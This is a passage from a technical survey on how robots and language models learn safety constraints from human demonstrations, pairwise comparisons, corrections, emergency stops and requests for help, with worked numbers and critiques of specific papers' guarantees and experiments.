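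Qadri and colleagues tested this with two simulated cars driving around a circular obstacle. One car could change its speed and direction about twice as sharply as the other. They collected about 200 demonstrations for each car, with different starts and goals, and used a method by Kim and colleagues to infer a constraint for each. They calculated each car's true tube numerically. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the less agile car's constraint covered a larger area around the same obstacle. The resemblance is mostly a visual judgment, because the accuracy scores compare the learned constraints with the obstacle itself. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to places the demonstrations did not cover.

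An agent that knows the tube, the region where failure is unavoidable, has fewer policies to search through, so it should need less training in that environment. But transferring the constraint to a different machine can cause problems. If the demonstrator's robot had weak brakes and needed 8 meters to stop from 2 meters per second, a robot that can stop in 2 meters will still keep the wider margin. It will stay safe but slow down far too early, and in a narrow street it may find no permitted path. A constraint from a very agile robot is close to the failure set and transfers better, as long as the new robot plans far enough ahead to allow for its own stopping distance. If it starts braking only when it reaches the learned boundary, it will be too late.

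This also limits what can be concluded from the transfer results of Yue and colleagues. An agent on a grid can change direction in every cell, so its tube and its failure set are almost the same. Tests on grids therefore provide little evidence about vehicles with momentum. Qadri and colleagues suspect that learners appear to recover the failure set because researchers in this field often use agile systems.

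They suggest collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all of the learned constraints forbid, but they have not tested this. It would multiply the number of demonstrations, and the benefit depends on which machines are available. When the tubes lie inside one another, as they do for robots that differ only in their brakes, the overlap is the smallest tube. Demonstrations from the robots with weaker brakes then add nothing, and the combined constraint still includes the stopping distance of the robot with the strongest brakes.

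A label can more easily separate the schoolyard from the stopping distance. If the evaluator marks the robot's position one meter outside the gate as allowed, the learner can infer that the forbidden region starts closer than that. This works only if the evaluator judges where the robot is, not whether it is about to violate the constraint. An evaluator who marks the approaching robot as unsafe is labeling the tube, which includes the stopping distance as well as the schoolyard.

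## Learning from comparisons

A person can compare two trips without being skilled enough to demonstrate a good one or having to judge each one separately. If the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes how the person chooses, a learner could work out the difference in reward between two trips from unlimited noisy comparisons. When the number of comparisons is limited, the precision of the estimate depends on which pairs the person compared and how close the options in each pair were.

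### Fitting a reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the length of a trip and the number of roads it crosses. (For a language model, the features usually come from the pretrained network with its last layer removed.) For comparison i, let xᵢ be the features of the preferred option minus those of the rejected one. The learner picks the weights θ that make the person's answers most probable, which means minimizing

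−Σᵢ ln σ(θ · xᵢ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

After n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights θ̂ and the true weights θ* satisfy

√( (1/n) Σᵢ ((θ̂ − θ*) · xᵢ)² ) ≤ C κ √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

The left side is the typical error in the predicted reward gap, averaged over the pairs the person actually compared. C is an unspecified constant, so the bound gives growth rates, not exact numbers. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes about twice as many for the same error. The factor κ equals 2 + e^D + e^(−D), where D is the largest possible reward gap between two options. It is 4 when D is 0, about 150 when D is 5, and about 22,000 when D is 10.

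### Why the best fit can produce a bad policy

A small error on the compared pairs doesn't guarantee a small error on the option the robot chooses. Suppose the data contain 1,000 comparisons between the medium and long routes, and only one between the medium route and an alley that is 2 points worse. The person picks the alley by mistake with probability 12%. If that happens, the best fit puts the alley as far above the medium route as the assumed reward range allows, because no other comparison involves the alley. The robot then takes the alley on every delivery. Averaged over both possible answers, the loss is 0.24 per delivery, and another million comparisons of the medium and long routes would not reduce it.

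Zhu and colleagues prove that in one case with only four options, the best fit's expected loss never falls below 0.1, however many comparisons the learner collects. In the same case, a pessimistic learner's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This learner keeps every set of weights that the bound has not ruled out, scores each policy by the lowest reward that any of those sets gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. After one comparison, the alley might be good or terrible, so the pessimistic robot stays on the medium route.

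Pessimism works only if the comparisons cover the best policy well, though they don't have to cover the bad ones. If the alley were the best route, the pessimistic robot would avoid it until someone compared it with other routes more often. For a safety constraint, avoiding a good option usually does less harm than choosing a bad one.

### Lopsided choices

A comparison gives the most information about the size of a reward gap when the person is about equally likely to choose either option. If the person prefers one option with probability p, the information from one comparison is p(1 − p), and the standard error of the estimated gap after n comparisons of the same pair is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

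| Reward gap | Chance of preferring the better option | p(1 − p) | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 602 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | About 88,000 |

A comparison at a gap of 5 therefore gives about 1/38 as much information as one at a gap of 0. This is a particular problem for constraints, because a stronger objection from the person makes the choice more lopsided.

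The bound by Zhu and colleagues implies an even larger increase. Its error grows with κ, so the number of comparisons grows with κ², which is about 1,400 times larger at a gap of 5 than at 0. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) reduces the factor in the error from κ to √κ, so the number of comparisons grows with κ, which matches the factor of 38. This bound is still exponential in the reward range.

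Splitting a large gap into smaller steps through intermediate options can reduce the number of comparisons needed to measure it. Suppose five steps of 2 points each connect the medium route to an option 10 points worse. Measuring each step with about 190 comparisons, or about 950 in total, gives an estimate of the whole gap with a standard error of 0.5. Comparing the two ends directly would take about 88,000 comparisons for the same precision. But the learner needs suitable intermediate options and doesn't know in advance which ones they are.

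### Avoiding the exponential cost

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to find a good policy. It studies online learning, where a language model keeps generating new replies for people to compare. Several earlier methods compared the current model's replies with the original model's. As the model improves, its replies almost always win, whether they are good or excellent, so the comparisons no longer show how to improve further.

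The SE-POPO algorithm replaces the opponent at intervals, starting with the original model. In each interval, it trains a new model to win comparisons against the current opponent, with a bonus for replies that might win more often than the data so far indicate. The trained model then becomes the next opponent. While the opponent is far from the best policy, each interval raises the reward by at least a constant amount. Once the opponent is close enough, win rates again distinguish good replies from excellent ones. If a reply's reward is at most 1 point higher than the opponent's, its shortfall in reward from the best reply is at most 20 R_max times its shortfall in win rate, where R_max is the full reward range.

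With about R_max intervals, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy is at most of order

d R_max⁷ ln(N/δ) / ε²,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and the formula leaves out further logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward is among the candidates, and that the best policy is not too far from the original model. It also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features, although Chen and colleagues extend the result beyond this.

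The seventh power that replaces the exponential is still large. If the older factor were exactly e^R_max, the new one would be smaller only for reward ranges above about 22. The experiments show a modest benefit. After three rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter model, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, compared with 73.0% for an earlier exploration method and 72.4% for a method without deliberate exploration. A reward model, rather than people, supplied the preferences in both training and this test.

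A separate test supports the reasoning about opponents. Chen and colleagues trained one model by comparing its own replies with each other and another by comparing its replies with the original model's. After the second round, the first model had an average reward of −3.35 and the second −4.09. Both beat the original model about 87% of the time, a rate too lopsided to show the difference between them.

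SE-POPO finds good replies without measuring how bad the worst ones are. That is enough if the model's task stays the same. But if someone later adds a reward for a forbidden reply, the learner needs an estimate of how large a reward the person's objection would outweigh. SE-POPO avoids collecting the lopsided comparisons, between good replies and very bad ones, that would help estimate this.

### Staying close to a reference policy

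Language-model training usually penalizes the model for moving away from a reference policy π₀, such as the model before preference training. The objective is

average reward − (1/η) × KL divergence from π₀,

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. The best policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by e^(ηR), where R is the reply's reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

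The penalty lets the learner improve with fewer comparisons, because a small error in the reward now causes only a small change in the policy. Suppose two replies have equal rewards and equal reference probabilities, and η = 1. If the learner estimates one reply's reward as 0.1 higher than the other's, it chooses that reply 52.5% of the time instead of 50%, and the objective falls by 0.00125. An error of 0.05 lowers the objective by 0.00031, a quarter as much. The loss is proportional to the square of the reward error, which shrinks as 1/√n with n comparisons, so the loss shrinks as 1/n. Reaching a loss of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons. Without the penalty, a tiny error can switch the model entirely from the better reply to the worse one, so the loss is proportional to the error and the number of comparisons needed is on the order of 1/ε².

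Earlier work reached the 1/ε rate with pessimism. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that the best-fitting reward is enough, because the penalty already keeps the policy near the data. For rewards between 0 and 1, the number of comparisons that suffices is

n ≥ 6η e^(2η+1) × coverage × ln(N/δ) / ε.

The coverage factor is 1 if both replies in each comparison come from the reference policy. The result also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the true reward is among N candidates. For a million candidates, η = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 203,000 comparisons. With η = 5 it is about 3 billion, so the exponential growth in the number of comparisons returns as the penalty weakens.

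The same property that makes learning fast also prevents the policy from eliminating forbidden replies. Wu and colleagues prove that the best policy gives any reply with at least e^(−η) times the probability that the reference model does. If the reference model gives a forbidden reply 10% of the time, the best policy with η = 1 still gives it at least 3.7% of the time. With η = 5 the minimum falls to 0.07%, but the guarantee then needs billions of comparisons. A small ε means only that the learned policy is close to the best policy under the penalty, which may itself break the rule.

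### Choosing and batching questions

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduce the time people spend waiting for the learner. Their algorithm collects pairs of trips without asking about them, and pauses for answers only when the unlabeled pairs would add enough new information. It then picks pairs that approximately maximize

ln det( V + Σ x xᵀ ),

where each x is again a feature difference and V summarizes the pairs the person has already judged. The determinant grows most when a pair differs in a feature that earlier pairs left uncertain. If 500 comparisons have already established how the person values distance, another pair that differs only in distance adds little.

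People can answer all the questions in a batch at the same time. If the algorithm pauses whenever the information measure doubles, it pauses at most about 156 times over 10,000 pairs of trips, given 10 features of total length at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a regularization parameter of 2. The guarantees assume the Bradley-Terry model, a reward that is linear in known features, and a solver that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward.

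Batching alone reduces waiting time but not the number of answers needed. A lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues, cited by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, shows that in the worst case, keeping losses during learning near the best possible rate requires the number of questions to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In easier cases, choosing which pairs to compare can reduce how many answers are needed. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the version that chose its questions performed best and needed far fewer answers, although a program generated those answers from the true reward. The selection formula also omits p(1 − p), so it can pick pairs with an obvious answer.

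Having people rank several replies also gets more from each session. Zhu and colleagues analyze the common practice of splitting a ranking of K replies into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which turns a ranking of four into six comparisons. This works, but fitting the whole ranking at once is more precise when there is plenty of data. They also cite advice against asking people to rank more than seven options.

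Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, instead ask the person to compare two sets of trips. This helps when violations are rare. Suppose a shortcut saves time on 99 trips out of 100 and enters the schoolyard on the other. If the person compares single trips, the shortcut looks better 99% of the time. A set of 300 shortcut trips has a 95% chance of including at least one violation, and a person who cares enough about it will prefer the set without the shortcut. One answer can then replace many, but the person has to review 600 trips to give it. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the person always identifies the set with the higher average reward.

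### The missing zero point

None of these methods shows which options are permitted, because comparisons give only relative costs. Suppose a learner fits costs of 2 for the short route, 0 for the medium one and 1 for the long one. Subtracting 1 from each gives 1, −1 and 0, and both sets of costs predict the same choices. But if a cost above 0 means "forbidden", the long route is forbidden under the first set and allowed under the second.

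Zhu and colleagues make the fitted reward unique by requiring the weights to add up to zero, a mathematical convention unrelated to what the person would permit. When people only compare a language model's replies to the same prompt, the learner can also add a different number to the costs for each prompt without changing any prediction. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether a reply to one prompt is worse than a reply to another.

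If replies are ranked correctly by harm, a few labels can locate the line between acceptable and unacceptable ones. With 1,000 ranked replies, binary search finds that line using 10 labels. But if the scores for each prompt are shifted by a different unknown amount, the learner may need labels for every prompt.

### Separate comparisons for safety

In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, people judge which reply in each pair is more helpful and which is more harmful. The method fits a reward to the helpfulness judgments and a cost to the harmfulness judgments, then trains the model to maximize average reward while keeping average cost at or below zero. Comparisons alone cannot establish which replies should have a cost above zero, so extra training terms push up the costs of replies judged harmful and push down the costs of those judged harmless.

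Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test on held-out prompts. They first train the model under a stricter version of the constraint, so that it is likely to pass. The trained model then answers m new prompts, and the cost model scores its replies. The model passes if

average cost + t × s / √m ≤ τ,

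where s is the standard deviation of the costs, τ is the permitted average, and t comes from Student's t-distribution for the chosen confidence. If the model fails, the algorithm returns no model. For 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and 90% confidence, the safety margin is about 0.2, so a model with an average cost of −0.3 would pass at τ = 0.

The probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ is at most δ if the sample average is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large samples, and the prompts in use resemble those in the test. The guarantee also assumes that the learned cost is correct. It accounts for random variation in which prompts were sampled but not for errors in the cost model, so reviewing more prompts cannot correct a cost that misrepresents what people object to.

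Chittepu and colleagues also drop Safe RLHF's extra terms and fit the cost to comparisons alone, so their default threshold of zero isn't based on anyone judging a reply acceptable. Because the constraint limits the average cost, very harmless replies can offset harmful ones.

One experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model, with 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 more for the safety test, at thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. The new method met all five thresholds, and Safe RLHF met the first three. Each setting was run only once. Another experiment ran 30 trials of the new method on a smaller model with 1,000 training samples and δ = 0.1, and none of the returned models was unsafe. If the trials were independent, 30 trials with no unsafe model would rule out a failure rate above 9.5% with 95% confidence, which is only just enough to support the promised limit of 10%. The trials resampled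 the same data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

GPT-4 also judged replies to 100 new prompts. It found the new method's reply more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 and less helpful on 30. On harmlessness, the new method won 46 and lost 29.

### Using known rewards

A learner that knows the rewards can infer a ban from comparisons without separate safety questions. Suppose the long route earns −6, and the robot knows of a permitted detour that earns −8. The person prefers the detour only 12% of the time if the long route is allowed, but almost always if it is forbidden. Each answer in favor of the detour multiplies the odds of a ban by about 8.4, so two such answers raise the odds from even to 70 to 1, whereas it took 24 demonstrations to reach 20 to 1. For a long route that earns −10, two comparisons with a permitted route at −12 would replace about 1,210 demonstrations.

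The permitted detour provides the zero point here. As with demonstrations, the learner can infer a false ban if it has the wrong rewards.

In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) describe Papadimitriou and Brown's (2024) Bayesian method for inferring constraints from preferences as an extension of methods that use demonstrations directly. Lin and Brown argue that it is more realistic to assume people's preferences mix several unknown goals, so a method can't rely on known rewards or on separate questions about safety.

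### Safety that evaluators share

Lin and Brown consider people who want different things but object to the same dangers. Each person's reward has a personal part and a shared penalty K for every unsafe step. If each step's personal reward is at most r in size and each trip has L steps, a penalty above 2Lr guarantees that everyone prefers every safe trip to every unsafe one. For 40 steps and r = 1, K must exceed 80. With such a penalty, a single reward fitted to unlimited comparisons also ranks every safe trip above every unsafe one, but it doesn't show where in the ranking the safe trips end.

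The fitted reward also includes people's personal goals, which can interfere when the robot gets a new task. Lin and Brown therefore learn a range of behaviors rather than trying to isolate the constraint. Their method groups the comparisons by person, infers a hidden variable that represents each person's goals, and learns behaviors that suit those goals. For a new task, the robot may only combine these behaviors, so it should inherit the safety they have in common.

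They tested two versions of the method in six simulated environments, such as reaching a target past hazards. A program generated the preferences. The table gives averages over the six environments. Reward is scaled so that a method with access to the true safety signal scores 1, and cost is scaled so that training on the new task's reward alone scores 1.

| Training | Task reward | Safety cost |
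|---|---|---|
| New task's reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus a reward from mixed comparisons, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combining behaviors learned from mixed comparisons (two versions) | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
| Task reward plus a reward from comparisons about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Access to the true safety signal | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Combining behaviors removed nearly all of the safety cost, but comparisons about safety alone did better on both measures. Asking people a separate question about safety seems worthwhile when they can answer it. The new method is more useful for existing data collected without that question. It also did worse in some environments than the averages suggest. In the task with a target and hazards, one version had a safety cost of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for adding the two rewards.

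The method depends on people agreeing about safety and reporting it accurately. When Lin and Brown flipped some preference labels at random, safety costs rose but task reward hardly changed. Someone who monitored only the robot's task reward would therefore not notice that the safety information had degraded.

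## Learning from corrections and emergency stops

People correct a robot while it is still moving, whereas they compare trips that are already over. A push to the left shows that the current plan should go further left, but not how much further.

Suppose the robot must stay at least θ meters from the schoolyard fence on its right, where θ is between 0 and 4. The robot guesses 2 and plans its path using that value. If the person pushes it to the left, the guess was too low, which rules out every value below 2. The push halves the range, like one answer in the binary search for a speed limit. Most constraints have several unknown numbers, in which case a correction rules out the candidates on one side of a line or plane through the current guess.

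### Two cuts from each correction

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, apply this idea to robots that use model predictive control (MPC). Such a robot plans a short way ahead, takes the first action, and then plans again. It knows its task and how it moves, but not the constraint, which has the form

g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ) ≤ 0.

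Here ξ is the planned trajectory, each feature φ is a number calculated from it, and the r weights θ are what the robot has to learn. The weight of φ₀ is fixed at 1, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number would not change the constraint. The robot picks the plan that minimizes

B(ξ, θ) = J(ξ) − μ ln(−g(ξ)),

where J is the cost of the task and μ is a small positive number. The logarithmic term grows without limit as the plan approaches the boundary, so the robot stays slightly inside it.

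A correction makes a direction cut and a safety cut in the set of candidate weights. The direction cut removes every candidate under which a small push of this kind would raise B, on the assumption that the push would lower B under the person's own weights. This cut always passes through the current guess, because the robot has already minimized B under that guess and a tiny push in any direction leaves B almost unchanged. The safety cut removes every candidate under which the current plan would break the rule, on the assumption that the person steps in before the robot breaks it. Both cuts are flat because g is a weighted sum.

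In the fence example, let g be θ minus the distance from the fence, let each meter of distance cost 1, and let μ = 0.5. If the robot guesses that θ is 2, it plans to pass the fence at 2.5 meters. After a push to the left, the direction cut leaves values of θ of at least 2, and the safety cut leaves values below 2.5. One push narrows the range from 4 meters to half a meter. But if the person wants a distance of 3 meters, the robot was already too close, and the safety cut removes the correct value.

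The next guess should be near the middle of the remaining candidates, because the robot can't control which way the person will push, and a cut through a guess near the edge might remove very few of them. Xie and colleagues use the center of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. Standard optimization software can calculate this point quickly, whereas the center of mass, a natural alternative, is very hard to compute exactly in high dimensions. According to the theorem they rely on, a cut through the ellipsoid's center leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the volume.

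### How many corrections are enough

Some small differences in the weights don't matter to the person. Suppose every set of weights within a distance ρ of some point is acceptable. These weights form a ball that correct cuts never touch, so the remaining volume can't fall below the volume of the ball. The guess must therefore become acceptable within

K = ⌈ ln(τᵣρʳ / Vol(Θ₀)) / ln(1 − 1/r) ⌉

corrections. Θ₀ is the initial set of candidates, usually a box, and Vol(Θ₀) is its volume. The volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions is τᵣ, and the brackets mean rounding up. In practice nobody knows ρ, so the engineer has to choose a value.

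For three features, a box of side 2 and ρ = 0.1, τ₃ is 4.19 and the box has a volume of 8. The formula gives ln(0.00419/8) / ln(2/3) = 18.6, which rounds up to 19 corrections. The table shows how the number grows.

| Features | Corrections for ρ = 0.1 | Corrections for ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 24 |
| 10 | 276 | 342 |
| 20 | 1,240 | 1,510 |

More precision takes few extra corrections, but more features take many. For a box of side s, the volume is sʳ, and −ln(1 − 1/r) is about 1/r when r is large. Substituting both gives

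K ≈ r² ln(s/ρ) − r ln τᵣ.

For moderate numbers of features, the first term dominates, so K grows roughly as r² log(1/ρ). One factor of r comes from the r weights the robot has to find, and the other from the theorem's guarantee that each correction removes at least 1/r of the volume. By Grünbaum's theorem, a cut through the center of mass removes at least 37%, so 64 corrections would be enough for 10 features if the cuts went through that center.

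In simulations, a program with access to the true constraint supplied the corrections. An arm with five unknown weights needed 25 to 30 corrections, compared with the formula's limit of 69. A pendulum with two unknown weights needed 11.8 on average, compared with a limit of 16. (Xie and colleagues print 17.28 because they leave out τ₂. The theorem's limit is also slightly too low for two features, since a cut through the center of a triangle can leave 5/9 of its area instead of half.) Picking a random remaining candidate instead of the center took 11.9 corrections on average, so using the center made little difference in this small problem, although the random choice gave more variable results.

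### When no candidate fits

If the initial box contains no acceptable weights, the remaining region shrinks toward the edge of the box. The algorithm therefore checks its last guess after K − 1 corrections. If that guess is very close to the edge, the algorithm reports that the candidates were probably wrong. Xie and colleagues tested this on the pendulum with a box that excluded the true weights. The guesses moved steadily toward the edge, and the algorithm stopped after seven corrections.

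This test can detect weights that are out of range, but the proof assumes that acceptable weights exist outside the box. If the person objects to noise and none of the features measures noise, there may be no such weights, in which case the theorem does not apply.

The test can also miss a wrong correction. If a mistaken push removes the right weights, later correct pushes drive the guesses toward the edge of the mistaken cut. That edge may be in the middle of the box, where the test detects nothing unusual, so the algorithm returns the wrong constraint. Averaging several pushes before each cut reduces this risk, because the theory requires corrections to be right only on average, but K then counts averaged corrections rather than individual pushes. Xie and colleagues suggest allowing some slack in each cut or filtering out suspicious corrections, but leave both to future work. *Robust Reward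 Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) applies cutting to batches of comparisons. It separates true preferences, whose cuts always keep the right reward, from false ones, whose cuts may remove it.

### Tests with people

Fifteen students at Arizona State University tried the method in two simulation games and on a real robot arm. In one game they used a keyboard to teach a drone to fly through a gate, and in the other they taught an arm to reach through a narrow slot. A trial failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the participant gave up. On the real arm, participants pushed the robot by hand to teach it to pour water into a sink while moving past, with a limit of 15 corrections.

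| Task | Trials per person | Success rate | Average corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone through a gate | 10 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Arm through a slot | 10 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring with a real arm | 5 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

These averages leave out the corrections used in failed trials. If every failed trial used its full allowance, the drone task took about 19 corrections per success and the pouring task about 10. A pouring trial counted as a success if more than 50 grams of water reached the sink, regardless of how much the robot spilled.

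The drone's constraint had 20 weights, so 15.7 corrections is far below the 1,240 in the table. That figure would also apply to the drone's larger box if ρ were larger in proportion. But the participants needed to teach only part of the constraint. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone kept approaching the top edge and people mostly corrected it there. The learned boundary matched the top edge but missed the bottom one. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if someone places a target below the gate. They recommend training with more varied targets, which would take more corrections.

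The choice of features also made the task easier. Engineers placed them at the gate's approximate distance from the start, so participants only had to teach the drone where the opening was. The initial weights kept the drone from reaching the gate until someone corrected it. Starting cautiously helps satisfy the assumption behind the safety cut, because people can then correct the robot before it breaks the rule. Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure. In one failed trial, the participant mistakenly sent the drone up at the beginning and could not undo the effect.

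### Which corrections are most informative

An earlier version of the method, in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020), learns a cost function instead of a constraint, and each correction rules out some of the candidate cost functions. It ignores the size of a push because methods that use the size assume that the corrected motion is better than the original. As the robot gets close to the right motion, only smaller and smaller pushes satisfy this assumption, and people easily overshoot. A push in a helpful direction remains valid whatever its size, and half of all possible directions are helpful.

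Seventeen volunteers used both kinds of method in two simulation games. When the method used only the direction of each correction, successful rounds took an average of 3.7 corrections for a robot arm and 3.3 for a quadrotor. When it also used the size, they took 11.2 and 12.2. Success rates were also higher with directions alone, at 98% against 80% for the arm and 94% against 82% for the quadrotor. But participants set the size of a correction by how long they held down a key, which is awkward, and a better interface might have narrowed the gap.

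More detailed corrections can reduce the number further. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) compared three kinds of feedback for a simulated toy car in three simulated homes. The teacher could name the best of 64 possible short paths, choose between the car's path and a random one, or give a general instruction such as "avoid doors". Naming the best path consistently took the fewest corrections. This makes sense because a choice among 64 options can carry up to six bits of information, while a choice between two can carry at most one. The order of the other two varied between homes.

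Programs acted as the teachers, so the experiments did not measure how much harder it is for a person to find the best of 64 paths than to compare two. When the teacher corrected the car only for mistakes above a high threshold, the corrections stopped while the car was still ignoring the stairs and chairs it was supposed to avoid. A teacher may therefore make few corrections because a robot's remaining mistakes fall below the threshold, even though the robot hasn't learned the rule.

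### Warnings from emergency stops

A stop doesn't show which way the robot should have gone, but it does show where the person lost confidence, and that is enough to build a warning system. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, show a person many runs of a robot, often in simulation, and ask them to stop any run that becomes unsafe. The system records the robot's state at each stop. With N recorded stops and an acceptable miss rate of ε, it then works as follows:

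1. For each recorded stop, find the distance to the nearest other one.
2. Sort these distances and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉.
3. In later runs, give a warning whenever the robot's state is within the threshold distance of any recorded stop.

On average, this catches at least a fraction 1 − ε of the runs that the person would have stopped. The proof uses conformal prediction, a statistical method based on ranks. If future failures come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, a new failure is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 failures. The proof doesn't require any assumption about the shape of the unsafe region.

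The threshold exists only if k is no larger than N, which Feldman and colleagues state as ε ≥ 1/(N + 1). A 95% guarantee therefore requires at least 19 recorded failures, and a 99% guarantee requires 99. If failures are rare, the person has to watch many more runs than that. If a robot fails on 1% of its runs, the person has to watch about 1,900 runs to record 19 failures.

The 95% is an average over many possible sets of recorded failures, so a system built from one unlucky set could do worse. In a simpler version of the method, where the scoring rule is fixed in advance, a system built from 19 failures has a 14% chance of catching fewer than 90% of future ones. It would take 59 failures to be 95% confident that a particular system catches at least 95% of future ones.

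The guarantee also does not limit false alarms, so a system that warned all the time would satisfy it. Feldman and colleagues reduce false alarms by also measuring how close the robot is to states from safe runs. The guarantee does not require early warnings either, because a warning counts even if it comes at the moment when the person would have pressed the button. The person can make warnings earlier by stopping runs before a collision is certain, but the system then also warns about states from which the robot could still have recovered.

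In one test, a simulated quadcopter collided with unfamiliar obstacles on 52% of its flights. Feldman and colleagues built a warning system from 25 collisions, which a program detected. When a warning switched the quadcopter to a backup controller that steered it toward earlier safe flights, the collision rate fell to 14%. When they instead treated the warning region as a forbidden zone, the rate fell only to 32%. The quadcopter avoided the places where it used to crash but began to hit the corners of the obstacles, where there were few recorded failures. The guarantee applies to the controller that produced the recorded runs, and changing the controller can create new kinds of failure.

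Changing the starting positions had a similar effect. A system trained only on collisions from one side of the room missed many more failures when flights started on the other side. When a quarter of the training data came from that side, the miss rate stayed near its 5% target.

Human stops worked as labels in two further tests, in which one of the researchers watched simulated flights and decided when to stop them. In the first test, the researcher stopped 45 of 200 flights by a quadcopter that steered by camera, and the resulting warning systems met their target miss rates on average. The second test used simulated flights to prepare a controller for a real quadcopter. The researcher stopped 52 of 100, mostly because the quadcopter flew too close to a table, a ladder or a gate. In 30 real flights with the modified controller, the quadcopter passed higher over the table and did not fly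 into the ladder.

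## Asking a human before acting when mistakes are irreversible

An emergency stop works only if someone is watching and reacts in time. A robot can instead judge when it needs help and ask before it acts. Asking first matters most when nobody can repair a mistake, which the usual guarantees of learning theory don't cover.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Online learning theory studies agents that have to perform well while they learn. An agent's regret is its total shortfall compared with some reference policy, and the usual goal is only for the average regret per step to approach zero. An agent that makes √T mistakes in T steps meets this goal. It makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 deliveries and 1,000 in a million, so its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. But the total number of mistakes keeps growing, so the falling average is little help if any mistake could be a fatal collision.

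The chance of getting through a series of deliveries without a catastrophe is the product of the chances for each one.

| Risk per delivery | No catastrophe in 1,000 deliveries | No catastrophe in 10,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% |

When mistakes are irreversible, an agent can't rely on trial and error to learn which actions are safe. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two actions. One earns a reward of 1 each time, and the other leads to a trap where every later reward is 0. In a second environment, the actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by acting, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them. Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that someone periodically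 resets the agent.

### A mentor and a measure of similarity

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a mentor. At each of T steps, the agent observes an input x, a list of n numbers describing its situation, and either acts or asks the mentor, who names the action they would take. The payoff μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent never observes payoffs, because in practice people see whether a crash happened but not how likely it was.

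If π is the mentor's policy, the agent's regret is

R = ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, aₜ).

If the mentor's actions would avoid catastrophe with probability 99% and the agent's with probability 95%, the regret is 0.04. The goal is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as T grows. The total added risk must therefore be smaller over a long deployment than over a short one, so the agent has to know T in advance and be more careful when T is large.

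To avoid asking every time, the agent has to reuse old answers. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume local generalization, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The right side is the distance between the two inputs multiplied by a constant L. If L is 0.01 per meter, advice from a spot 10 centimeters away changes the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most 0.001.

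### When too few questions lead to catastrophe

Local generalization alone does not solve the problem. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions an agent asks grows more slowly than time, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In the worst case, the agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

Their proof uses random inputs between 0 and 1 and two actions. They divide the range into equal sections and flip a coin for each one to decide which action is safe there. The safe action has a payoff of 1. The other action's payoff is also 1 at the edges of the section but dips in the middle by as much as local generalization allows. Because both payoffs are 1 at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next. Advice about one section gives no information about the others because each has its own coin flip.

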